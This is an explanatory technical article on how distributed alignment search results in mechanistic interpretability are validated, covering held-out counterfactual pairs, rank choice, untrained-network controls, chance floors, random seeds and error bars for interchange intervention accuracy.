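# How distributed alignment search results are tested: held-out pairs, rank sweeps, untrained networks and control variables

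## What the method does and what its score means

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a trained neural network reaches its answers by a particular algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the procedures inside neural networks from the numbers they compute along the way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS on two small tasks, and *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A DAS experiment produces a score between 0 and 1, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Researchers usually take a high score as evidence that the network computes the algorithm's variables, but the search trains one part of the experiment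 to make the score high, so a high score can also occur when the network does not compute them.

### From an algorithm to a predicted answer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer's state is a list of numbers, which the next layer uses to compute its own state. Training sets the weights used in these computations but doesn't label what any of the numbers represent. A researcher who suspects that the network follows some procedure therefore starts by writing the procedure down as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables and the rules for computing some of them from others. For the task "are both inputs true?", the model could have two inputs P and Q, two intermediate variables V1 and V2 that copy them, and an output that is true when V1 and V2 are both true.

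Many different algorithms give the same answers, so correct answers alone cannot show which one a network uses. An interchange intervention gives more evidence, using two inputs called the base and the source. The researcher runs the source input and records the value of one variable, then runs the base input while holding that variable at the recorded value. For example, if the base is (false, true), the source is (true, true) and the variable is V1, then V1 takes the source's value, true, while V2 keeps the base's value, also true. The output becomes true, although the base gives false without the intervention.

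The algorithm's output after such a swap is the counterfactual label, which serves as a prediction about the network. If some part of the network's state plays the role of V1, copying that part from the source run into the base run should make the network output true as well.

### A worked example with two hidden units

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 (false) or 1 (true), and it has two hidden units:

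h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

An output above zero counts as true. The network gets all four cases right.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, but it does not store V1 in h1 and V2 in h2. To test that alignment with base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], we copy h1 = 0.60 from the source run and keep h2 = 0.94 from the base run. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false, but the counterfactual label is true.

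The trouble is that each hidden unit mixes both inputs. The weights turn the input vector by 20°, and turning the hidden state back by 20° separates the two again:

y1 = h1 cos 20° + h2 sin 20° = x1

y2 = −h1 sin 20° + h2 cos 20° = x2

In these coordinates the base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 1). Copying y1 from the source into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicts. The network therefore has a part that behaves like V1. That part is a direction across both units, so inspecting single units would not find it.

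Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping y1 gives the counterfactual label on all 16. Swapping h1, the wrong part, gives it on 15, so a false hypothesis can score 94%. Leaving the state unchanged gives it on 12, a score of 75%.

### Finding the rotation by training

The angle is known in the example but not in a real network, where the state may have thousands of dimensions. DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction used to train networks. The procedure is as follows.

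1. Choose a site and a rank. The site is the layer, and in a language model also the token position, whose state the experiment will change. The rank is the number of dimensions to swap. Standard DAS cannot learn the rank: for a state of 1,024 dimensions, as Wu and colleagues point out, one should in principle repeat the search 1,024 times, and in practice researchers try a few values. Their own variant, Boundless DAS, learns the rank along with the rotation.
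2. Sample pairs of base and source inputs, and compute the counterfactual label of each pair with the high-level causal model. An algorithm with several intermediate variables can take a separate source for each.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the two states at the site by an orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix changes the coordinates and preserves all lengths and angles.
4. In the new coordinates, overwrite the first k numbers of the base state with those of the source state, where k is the rank.
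5. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish its computation on the base input.
6. Compare the network's output with the counterfactual label, and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

The trained matrix R is the alignment map. If P is the matrix whose k columns are the swapped directions, steps 3 to 5 shrink to one line, in the form that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use:

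h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the states at the site in the base run and the source run. P Pᵀ projects their difference onto the chosen subspace, and the swap adds the result to the base state. In the conjunction network, P has one column, (cos 20°, sin 20°).

The error in step 6 is the cross-entropy, which for a set of training pairs is

loss(R) = − Σ log p(counterfactual label | base input, swapped state)

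where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label after the swap. The loss reaches zero when the network gives every counterfactual label a probability of 1. Only final outputs enter the formula. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, draw attention to this: DAS hardly looks at how values of the state correspond to values of the variable, and its users assume that a map with a low loss is evidence enough. The loss contains no term for whether the network makes any use of the subspace on ordinary inputs.

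### Counting the hits

IIA is the share of pairs on which the swap has the predicted result:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [network's answer after the swap = counterfactual label]

The bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ, and N is the number of pairs. In the conjunction network, the rotated swap has an IIA of 16/16 and the swap of h1 has an IIA of 15/16. In theory the sum covers every combination of base and source, but for any network of practical size it covers only a sample, and the choice of sample affects the score. IIA is still the usual measure. For example, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to grade how faithfully an algorithm describes a network.

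If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*, their account of the underlying theory. A network's task accuracy is therefore a natural reference point for its IIA, but only a rough upper limit. In Wu and colleagues' task, Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, and the best alignments had an IIA of 85% or higher. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap occasionally puts the network into a better state than its own.

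IIA leaves out which pairs fail and how large the effect of a swap is. The h1 swap's single miss, on base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], will recur every time that pair comes up, so a test set with many such pairs would give the same swap a far lower score. Because IIA depends only on which answer ranks first, a subspace that barely tips the output and one that pushes it well past anything the source input itself produces can both score 1.

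### Hierarchical equality and MoNLI

Most of the evidence about controls goes back to the two tasks on which Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS.

The hierarchical equality task takes two pairs of objects as input. The answer is true if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The network is a small feed-forward one with three layers, and it receives each object as a random vector. In the version that Sutter and colleagues rebuilt, each vector has 4 numbers and each hidden layer has 16 units. The original network reached 100% accuracy on inputs that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues then generated 640,000 base-source pairs for each high-level model to train the rotation.

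Three high-level causal models of the task were compared. The first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. The second computes only the left equality as an intermediate step and leaves the rest to the end. The third stores only the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so they can be distinguished only by swaps, which copy an intermediate value from a source input to a base input. With base (A, A, B, B) and source (C, C, B, B), copying the left equality leaves the counterfactual label true, because the left pair matches in both inputs. Copying the identity of the first object turns the base into (C, A, B, B), which makes the label false.

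A good test pair has a label that neither input would produce on its own. Geiger and colleagues give an example in their theory paper, where the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). The answer for both is false. Copying the left relation from the source makes both pairs unequal, so the counterfactual label is true. A network would get this label wrong if the swap didn't change its output or if it repeated the source's answer.

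The second task is Monotonicity Natural Language Inference (MoNLI), a set of 2,678 sentence pairs. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced it to study negation. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis; if it does not, the label is "neutral". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Removing "not" from both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The word "not" has this effect in 1,202 of the pairs.

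A short algorithm solves all of MoNLI. It checks whether the premise word entails the hypothesis word and reverses the result if "not" is present. The full high-level causal model has one variable for the relation between the words and one for negation. A reduced model keeps only the word relation, and a third stores the identity of one of the words. The network is BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned on the task. A rotation covering all tokens would be too large, so the search uses only the 768 numbers that a layer holds for a special classification token. The model computes its final answer from this token.

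A swap works as it does with the shapes. Suppose the base has "taxi" in the premise and "car" in the hypothesis, without negation, and the source is the plants-and-flowers pair with "not". Both are entailments. In the source, though, the word "plants" does not itself entail "flowers", since plants need not be flowers. Copying this word relation into the base, which has no "not" to reverse it, makes the counterfactual label "neutral".

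On both tasks the best rotations reached an IIA of 100% at some layer and rank.

### What else can produce a high score

Such a result is meant to show that the network computes the variable and stores it in the subspace that DAS found, but the same score could have several other explanations.

The rotation may have memorised its training pairs. For BERT's 768 dimensions, it is an orthogonal matrix with about 590,000 entries, slightly less than half of which can vary freely. Geiger and colleagues trained it on 10,000 to 24,000 pairs for MoNLI, so it had plenty of free parameters to fit chance patterns in the sample. For Alpaca, the matrix has 16.8 million entries.

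The score may also look better than it is. Gradient descent starts from a random rotation and can stop at different places on different runs, so reporting only a lucky run overstates what the method usually finds. The baseline may be high too. In the conjunction network, doing nothing scores 75%, so an IIA of 80% would be a poor result.

If the subspace is too large, the swap no longer isolates a variable. At full rank it copies the entire source state, so the network answers as it would for the source. On any task where the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, the score is then as high as the network's accuracy allows, even though no variable has been located. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that a smaller subspace has the same effect once it contains every difference between the base and source states. How much this raises the score depends on the pairs. Copying both hidden units of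 the conjunction network matches only 12 of the 16 labels, because those labels also depend on the base input.

Training the network may have contributed nothing to a high IIA. A large network with random weights has many directions in its activation space, and a search can find some that happen to change the output as required. Geiger and colleagues saw IIA rise on random networks once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% IIA on untrained language models using non-linear alignment maps instead of rotations.

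A related worry is that the state at a site in a trained network may retain so much of the input that a search can make the output follow almost any rule, including one that the network's task does not require. New test pairs would not expose this if the rule applies to them too. Researchers had the same dispute earlier about probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a variable off a network's states. A good enough probe may succeed because of its own learning, whether or not the network uses the information.

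Finally, the swap itself can create the effect. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) retells a three-unit example from Makelov and colleagues. The network receives a number x and returns it. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. On ordinary inputs, only the third unit affects the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second is always zero. Swapping along the direction that points equally into the first and second units, with base x = 1 and source x = 3, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 + 1 = 3, the source's value. The swap scores perfectly because it activates the second unit, which no ordinary input does.

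The developers of DAS disagree that this should be called an illusion. According to Laird, they reply that even the direction of the third unit, which the network plainly uses, has a component that the output weights cancel, so a test that rejected every direction with such a component would reject this one too. The example's arithmetic, which is not in dispute, shows that IIA can reach 100% even if the second unit stays at zero on every input the network will ever receive.

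## Testing on counterfactual pairs kept out of training

A rotation that has only memorised its training pairs should fail on other pairs. Researchers therefore keep some base-source pairs out of training and compute IIA on those. How much memorisation this test can rule out depends on what the held-out pairs share with the training pairs, which may be a sentence, a name, a template or only the task.

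### Making the pairs

The high-level causal model supplies the counterfactual labels, so a researcher can generate as many labelled pairs as the inputs allow. But in the hierarchical equality task, two random vectors almost never match, so drawing all objects independently would make nearly every equality false, and most swaps would copy a value that the base already had. Sutter and colleagues draw the inputs so that each of the two equalities holds half of the time. They swap the left equality in a third of the pairs, the right one in another third, and both in the rest. Geiger and colleagues also mix single and double swaps and balance the two labels.

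With sentences, a swap can also produce a question without a clear answer. If a MoNLI pair combined "car" with "tree", it would be unclear whether one entails the other. For the model that stores a word's identity, Geiger and colleagues therefore chose a replacement that is more general or more specific than the word it is compared with, and put it into a sentence template from the training data.

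Templates can also turn small data sets into larger ones. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) presents a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, nearly all of them from existing test suites with fewer than 50 items each. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". To make a pair, the program draws a singular and a plural subject, then fills every other slot in the template the same way in both sentences. Recombining the fillings gives hundreds of pairs, but they repeat the same few words.

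The number of pairs can also be misleading because the pairs reuse the same inputs. With one source per base, n inputs form n² ordered pairs, so the 2,678 examples in MoNLI could form about 7.2 million. If a researcher splits these pairs at random, almost every example ends up on both sides of the split. A rotation can then do well on the test pairs even if it would not work on new inputs. It only needs a subspace that happens to separate the training inputs on which the variable is true from those on which it is false, and that changes the output when swapped. Such a subspace also works for new pairings of the same inputs, so memorising one value per example would in effect be enough to label all 7.2 million pairs.

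### What the test pairs share with training

"Held out" can thus refer to tests of very different strength.

| New in the test | Possibly familiar from training | What a high score argues against |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of base and source | Both inputs | Memorised labels of single pairs |
| The inputs | Their words, names and templates | Memorised values of single inputs |
| The names or other entities | The templates | Features of particular names |
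| The templates or instructions | The names | Features of one wording or word order |
| A test set hidden by a benchmark | Depends on how the benchmark built it | Settings chosen to suit the public test set |

The rows are not strictly ordered, because a test can use new names with the same templates, or new templates with the same names. A hidden test set may contain any kind of pair. It guards against overfitting from the researcher's choices as well as from training the rotation.

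### Training scores in the original experiments

In the paper that introduced DAS, both main results tables report IIA on training data, according to their captions. These scores, including the 100% alignments, therefore come from the pairs used to train the rotation. Geiger and colleagues also made separate test sets, with 19,200 pairs for each model of hierarchical equality and 1,920 or 1,000 for the models of MoNLI, but the scores in these tables don't come from them.

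For hierarchical equality this probably matters little. A swap depends on the chosen subspace, not on the axes within it, so a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional state has k(d − k) free parameters. The perfect alignment used 8 dimensions per variable in a layer of 16 units, which leaves 8 × 8 = 64 free parameters to fit 640,000 training pairs. The paper's results are also evidence against memorisation. With equally many training pairs, the alternative model that stores the first object's identity reached an IIA of only 0.49 to 0.55. A rotation that could memorise pairs would have scored well there too.

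The MoNLI results are less reassuring because the subspace has far more free parameters than there are training pairs. A subspace of 256 dimensions in BERT's 768 has 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters, and the causal model that contains only the word relation had 10,000 training pairs. That model reached 100%, but the model that stores a word's identity also scored between 88% and 96%. Geiger and colleagues found that the subspace for the word relation splits almost perfectly into two subspaces for word identity, which would explain why both models do well. Memorisation would also produce two high scores, and testing on the training data cannot show which explanation is correct.

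Sutter and colleagues later showed how far a training score can depend on the number of pairs. They tested the first-object model of hierarchical equality again, this time with a non-linear alignment map. The map reached an IIA of over 0.99 on its training set when that set had 1,000 samples, but no more than 0.55 when it had 1,280,000. Both tests used the same kind of network, and its hidden states were all different on 1,280,000 random inputs, so it had kept the information needed to tell the inputs apart. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to fit so many samples. The score of 0.99 therefore shows only that the map could memorise 1,000 samples.

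### Splits in the benchmarks

For each task in CausalGym, Arora and colleagues train on 400 examples and test on 100 that do not overlap with them. They search for a single direction, which has d − 1 free parameters in a d-dimensional state. In the largest model they benchmark, d is 4,096, so there are about ten times as many free parameters as training examples, which makes a separate test set necessary. Since both sets come from the same template, the test examples are mostly new combinations of words seen in training. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's description of the released data, each pair also appears with base and source swapped, so the 100 test examples contain only 50 distinct pairs.

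CausalGym has a smaller leak in its summary score. At each layer, it takes the region of the sentence where a method does best on the examples being scored, so the choice of region is fitted to those examples even though the direction was not trained on them. Making such choices on a third set of pairs avoids this. For example, Sutter and colleagues set aside 10,000 samples for evaluation during the search and another 10,000 for the final test on hierarchical equality.

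Test pairs generated from templates can also end up in the training data by accident, when the program draws the same combination twice. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked their own data and found that 5 to 8 of the 50 test pairs in each of three tasks also occurred in training. These tasks were about words such as "ever", which need an earlier word such as "no". They rebuilt the two tasks with the most overlap and repeated the measurement in 14 models. Their conclusion about whether DAS exceeded the full effect of the source input stayed the same in 25 of the 28 cases. Of the other three, two moved up and one moved down, so the duplicates had not produced the result.

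*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of factual knowledge in language models, uses a stricter design. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes, such as a city's continent and language. A base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of" and a source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". If a subspace stores the continent, replacing its value in the base with the value from the source should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The benchmark also scores whether other attributes stay the same.

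RAVEL has two settings for testing generalisation:

- In the Entity setting, half of the entities are for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. All three parts use the same templates. For the 3,552 cities, this means 1,776 for training and 888 for each of the other parts.
- In the Context setting, Huang and colleagues split the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and keep the entities the same. The number of templates ranges from 50 for occupations to 150 for cities.

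A subspace that only captures features of training cities such as Paris and Tokyo should do poorly in the Entity setting, and one that depends on the words around the city's name should do poorly in the Context setting. Neither setting changes the entities and the templates together, so a method could pass both tests and still fail on a new city in a new sentence. Even when a test city is new, its continent will usually have been the answer for many training cities. Huang and colleagues also generally restrict the analysis to facts that the model gets right, so a good test score is little evidence about entities the model does not know.

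Scores on even a well-designed test set tend to be too high once researchers have used it to choose a layer, a rank or a training schedule. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true IIA of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 100 pairs. Each measured score then has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points from sampling error. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has a private test set as well as a public one. Researchers cannot tune their settings on the private set, so scores on it are harder to inflate in this way. The private set tests new names or wordings only if its designers included them.

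Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignment they found in Alpaca depended on wording. The model had to say whether an amount lay between two prices. They changed the price range, inserted irrelevant text and changed the words the model should answer with. They concluded that the alignment was robust to changes in inputs and instructions. This is a stricter test than a random split of the original pairs, because a subspace tied to one price range or to the words "yes" and "no" would probably fail under at least one of the three changes.

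### New names in an untrained network

An appendix by Sutter and colleagues gives the clearest case of a data split changing the conclusion. They used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana".

Their high-level causal model has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. If the giver is the person mentioned first, the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If the giver is the person mentioned second, as Kristi is here, the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. In a source sentence about Anna and Tom where Anna is mentioned first and is the giver, the value is ABAB. Copying that value into the sentence about Juana and Kristi makes "Kristi" the counterfactual label. This label is a name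 from the base sentence, so the swap has to transfer the order without transferring Anna or Tom.

Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment maps on a million such interventions, in two passes, and swapped half of the state's dimensions. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared no sentences but could share names. The perfect IIA on untrained language models, mentioned in the previous section, comes from this split.

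The stricter test used one set of names for training and a completely different set for evaluation. The interventions were at layer 12 of Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, in both an untrained and a fully trained version.

| Pythia-410m | Non-linear map, names may recur | Non-linear map, all test names new |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Near-perfect | Perfect |

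On the trained network, a linear map also kept what Sutter and colleagues call reasonably high alignment when tested on the new names. Alignment failed only on the untrained network, where the earlier success may have depended on the same names appearing again.

One plausible reason is that, in an untrained network, the map must turn the state into one from which random weights will rank "Kristi" above "Juana". Random weights treat every name differently, so the map may have to learn this separately for each name, and it cannot do so for names absent from its training pairs. A trained network already has mechanisms that handle names in general, and a map can use them for new names too.

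The experiment is a strong argument for splitting by name, but it covers one model size and one task. An untrained network can still score well on new inputs. In hierarchical equality, each object is a vector drawn from a continuous range, so the objects in the test pairs are almost certainly all new, yet the most complex non-linear maps still reached more than 80% IIA on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues note that their theory does not explain this generalisation to unseen data, since it guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that it can be learned.

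A low test score can also result from a search that did not finish. In a search on an untrained Pythia with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then fell suddenly. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the IOI experiment on five versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. In one version, they found no good alignment although the network had learned the task, and they suspect that the map was poorly trained. Reporting IIA on both training and test pairs helps to distinguish a failed search from memorisation. A high training score with a low test score points to memorisation, while low scores on both suggest that the search failed or that there was nothing to find.

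### Effects that all inputs share

A held-out test cannot detect a fault that is the same on every input. The three-unit network from the previous section, whose output is twice the second unit plus the third, is an exact example. With base b and source s, the swapped state is

(b + (s − b)/2, (s − b)/2, b)

and the output is 2 × (s − b)/2 + b = s. This holds for every b and every s. A researcher could train the direction on the numbers from 1 to 10, test it on numbers in the millions and still find a perfect score. The direction generalises fully, even though its effect runs through a unit that the network never uses.

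Tanyel and Ayvaz put the general point as a formula. Let e be the effect of swapping along a direction d for the pairs of one entity i, such as a city. It has two parts:

e_i(d) = s(d) + r_i(d)

Here s is the average effect over all entities, and r_i is entity i's deviation from that average. During training, the search can fit the deviations of the training entities. On new entities drawn from the same distribution, r_i averages to zero, so the expected test score is s. But s includes every change common to all entities, whether or not the network produces it on ordinary inputs. For example, if a swap increases the model's attention to a word in every sentence, that effect is part of s.

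Suppose that replacing the whole base input with the source input raises the log odds of the source answer over the base answer by 4. Intervening on a learned direction raises them by 7 on the training cities and by 6 on held-out cities. Testing on held-out cities removes the 1 unit due to memorisation, but the intervention still has an effect 2 units larger than replacing the whole input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found this kind of surplus in real language models. They trained DAS to find a single direction in the last state before the output, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared the effect of swapping along that direction with the full effect of the input, which is the change in log odds when the source replaces the base entirely. The learned direction can exceed the full effect because swapping the rest of the state as well would reduce the change. In one typical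 case, Llama-3.2-3B had to name the language spoken in a city, and DAS exceeded the full effect on all 100 test pairs.

They then made the test pairs progressively less like the training pairs. For IOI, they trained on ten sentence templates and tested on five others. DAS exceeded the full effect in all 13 models that had a usable version of the two-name task. The table gives the other tests. A case is one task in one model. The middle column counts the cases in which a search on the training pairs found at least one direction that exceeded the full effect on the test pairs.

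| Test pairs | Cases where some direction exceeded the full effect | Cases among these where DAS did |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, new prompts | 224 | 223 |
| Grammatical constructions, no shared strings | 196 | 172 |
| Grammatical constructions, different test distribution | 97 of 210 | 90 |
| Sentiment, another template | 60 of 121 | 54 |

The first two rows are the usual held-out tests, and the surplus remains in most cases. In the last two, the test sentences differ more from the training sentences. In the sentiment test, for example, Tanyel and Ayvaz take the direction from sentences about a movie and apply it to another template. The surplus often disappears in these two rows, and the median effect of DAS falls to 0.83 times the full effect for sentiment and 0.45 times for the grammatical constructions.

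The large change of wording seems to have weakened the learned directions as a whole, rather than removing only the part of their effect that the network does not produce itself. In more than half of the grammatical cases and about half of the sentiment cases, no direction found on the training pairs still exceeded the full effect. Where at least one did, DAS usually did too, in 90 of 97 grammatical cases and 54 of 60 sentiment cases.

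## Chance levels, random seeds and error bars

An IIA of 0.80 on held-out pairs can be good or poor, depending on the score for the same pairs without a swap and on how well the network does the task. Luck in the search or in the choice of pairs may also have affected the score.

### The score of an intervention that does nothing

Suppose that a network answers every base input correctly, and that copying the variable leaves the label unchanged in 60% of the pairs. An intervention that does nothing then scores 0.60, because in those pairs the network's ordinary answer is already the counterfactual label. Only the other 40% can reward a swap. A subspace with an IIA of 0.80 has gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.40, which is half of what was available:

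share recovered = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5

The online explainer *Interchange Interventions & DAS* recommends this kind of rescaling because a raw score is hard to read by itself.

If the network makes mistakes, the floor shifts a little. On a pair whose label changes, an idle intervention can only be right if the network gets the base input wrong. With two possible answers, a task accuracy of a and a share u of unchanged labels, the floor is

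floor = u·a + (1 − u)(1 − a)

provided that mistakes are equally common in both groups of pairs. For u = 0.6 and a = 0.85, this gives 0.57.

The floor therefore depends on how the researcher builds the pairs. In hierarchical equality, as Sutter and colleagues sample it, the copied relation differs from the one it replaces half of the time, and each difference reverses the correct answer, so an intervention that does nothing scores 0.50. In CausalGym, the base and source always have different answers and the counterfactual label is the source's, so doing nothing scores at most the network's error rate. An IIA of 0.40 would be below the floor in hierarchical equality but would show a real effect in CausalGym.

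Always giving the same answer, another strategy that needs no variable, scores 0.50 on the balanced equality data of Geiger and colleagues. Their brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring units, which uses no rotation, reached 0.60 for the model with both equalities, a fifth of the way from 0.50 to a perfect score of 1. In the conjunction network, always answering "false" scores 75%, the same as making no swap, because only 4 of the 16 counterfactual labels are true. The wrong swap scores 94%, which is still three quarters of the way from 75% to 100%, so rescaling alone does not show that a hypothesis is false.

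The chance level also depends on the measure. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of the network's uses of a label that are correct, and recall R is the share of cases with that label that the network labels correctly. On data split evenly between "true" and "false", a network that always answers "true" has P = 0.5 and R = 1 for that label, so its F1 is 0.667. Its F1 for "false" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.333, although its accuracy is 0.50.

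Ming's *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026), a replication of the MoNLI experiment, measured an IIA of 0.36 to 0.39 on a BERT network with random weights and called it well below the chance level of 0.50. Guessing would hardly ever score so low, because its standard error on 1,000 balanced pairs is 0.016. But networks with several randomised layers had a task F1 of 0.333, which is the macro-F1 of a constant answer on balanced data. Ming may have computed IIA as a macro-F1 too, in which case the random network scored slightly above a constant answer.

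### The network's own accuracy as a ceiling

The usual ceiling is the network's accuracy without interventions, and Sutter and colleagues compare their IIA with it. If a network answers 85% of the questions correctly, as Alpaca did, and the floor is 0.50, an IIA of 0.80 covers 0.30 of the 0.35 between floor and ceiling, or 86%, which is a better result than the raw score suggests.

A trained swap can exceed this ceiling, which is the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues, quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz, suggest that a linear map with an IIA above the network's accuracy may have partly learned the task itself. The problem is clearest in networks that cannot do the task, where a high IIA cannot describe how the network solves it. The Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned IOI, yet Sutter and colleagues could still align the name-order algorithm with them by using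 non-linear maps. When a network performs no better than chance, the ceiling equals the floor and the rescaled score has no meaning.

### IIA and the log odds ratio

CausalGym uses a different score, the log odds ratio. Arora and colleagues define it as the change that the swap causes in the log odds of the source answer over the base answer:

log odds ratio = log(p_source / p_base) after the swap − log(p_source / p_base) before the swap

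A value of 0 means no effect. The following made-up example compares the two measures on one pair whose counterfactual label is the source answer.

| Intervention | p_base | p_source | Log odds ratio | Hit for IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| Swap A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.96 | No |
| Swap B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.20 | Yes |
| Swap C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 6.58 | Yes |

Swaps A and B have almost the same effect but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Swap C has three times the effect of B and the same IIA. Once every pair is a hit, IIA cannot rise. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 combinations of model and task in which DAS changed the log odds by more than replacing the whole input did. In 317 of them, both interventions got every test pair right, so their accuracies were the same even though their effects on the log odds differed.

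The log odds ratio has no such limit, which also makes it harder to interpret. A few pairs can produce a large average while many others fail. Making an unlikely word even less likely also raises the score, even if the answer doesn't visibly change. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an extreme case in sentences where the base answer was "ever". The models gave this word a median probability below 1%, yet lowering it further accounted for 79% to 95% of the largest log-odds effect that one direction could produce, depending on the model.

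The scale also differs between models. In CausalGym, DAS scores 3.94 on average for the smallest Pythia model and 10.74 for the one-billion-parameter model. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore divide each effect by the full effect of the input. Reporting this ratio with IIA shows how far the swap moves the output and how often it produces the right answer.

### Reporting the best of several runs

The search result depends on the starting point, so Geiger and colleagues ran the search three times and reported the best result. This is reasonable for testing whether a suitable subspace exists, since finding one is enough and a failed search is only weak evidence that there is none.

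The best score rises with the number of searches. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Comparing the best scores of two causal models or two networks is therefore fair only if both get the same number of searches.

Ming's replication shows how much the random seed can affect the result. It used layer 9 of BERT and 256 dimensions per variable, the setting in which Geiger and colleagues reported an IIA of 1.00. Three seeds gave 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952, with a mean of 0.905. Ming used the best run as the baseline for the later tests, and attributes the gap of 0.048 between it and the original score to small differences in data sampling or tokenization. Seed variation could also explain the gap, since scores differed by as much as 0.08 between seeds.

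The mean is also uncertain because there are only three runs. Their standard deviation is 0.042, and a 95% interval for the mean extends from 0.80 to above 1. The choice of baseline doesn't affect Ming's comparison with a fully random network, whose IIA is less than half as high, but it would matter if the difference were only a few points.

Sutter and colleagues' main figure on hierarchical equality shows the maximum over ten runs as a bar and marks the mean with a 95% interval, so a reader can see whether any search succeeded and what a typical one achieved. Another of their figures is less consistent, with means over five runs in one panel and maxima in the other. Their IIA of more than 80% on untrained networks comes from the panel of maxima.

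Choosing the best site can also inflate scores, and CausalGym does this when it takes the best region in each layer. If a method has no effect at any of seven regions and the average score at each has an independent standard error of 0.2, the highest of the seven will be about 0.27. Arora and colleagues applied the same selection to a random direction, which scored only 0.01 to 0.05 when averaged over the tasks. Selection therefore adds far too little to explain the scores of DAS, although it could still affect a close comparison between two methods.

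Choosing the best layer requires a wider error bar. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the search for a sentiment direction that the original study had reported at 109.8% of the full effect. They estimated 114.7%, with an error band from 85.0% to 137.4% that holds for all layers at once.

### Pairs that share inputs

Even with a fixed subspace, IIA varies with the pairs in the test set. For N independent pairs, its standard error is

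SE = √(IIA × (1 − IIA) / N)

An IIA of 0.90 on 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.03, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96. The standard error formula fails for a perfect score because it gives zero, even though a subspace with a true IIA of 0.97 would get all 100 pairs right about 5% of the time.

Pairs are often not independent. If each of the 50 distinct pairs in a CausalGym test set always succeeds or fails together with its mirror image, the standard error is 0.042. When a researcher combines 100 inputs into 10,000 pairs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.003, but the actual error can be much larger because one input that the subspace handles badly can make about 200 pairs fail.

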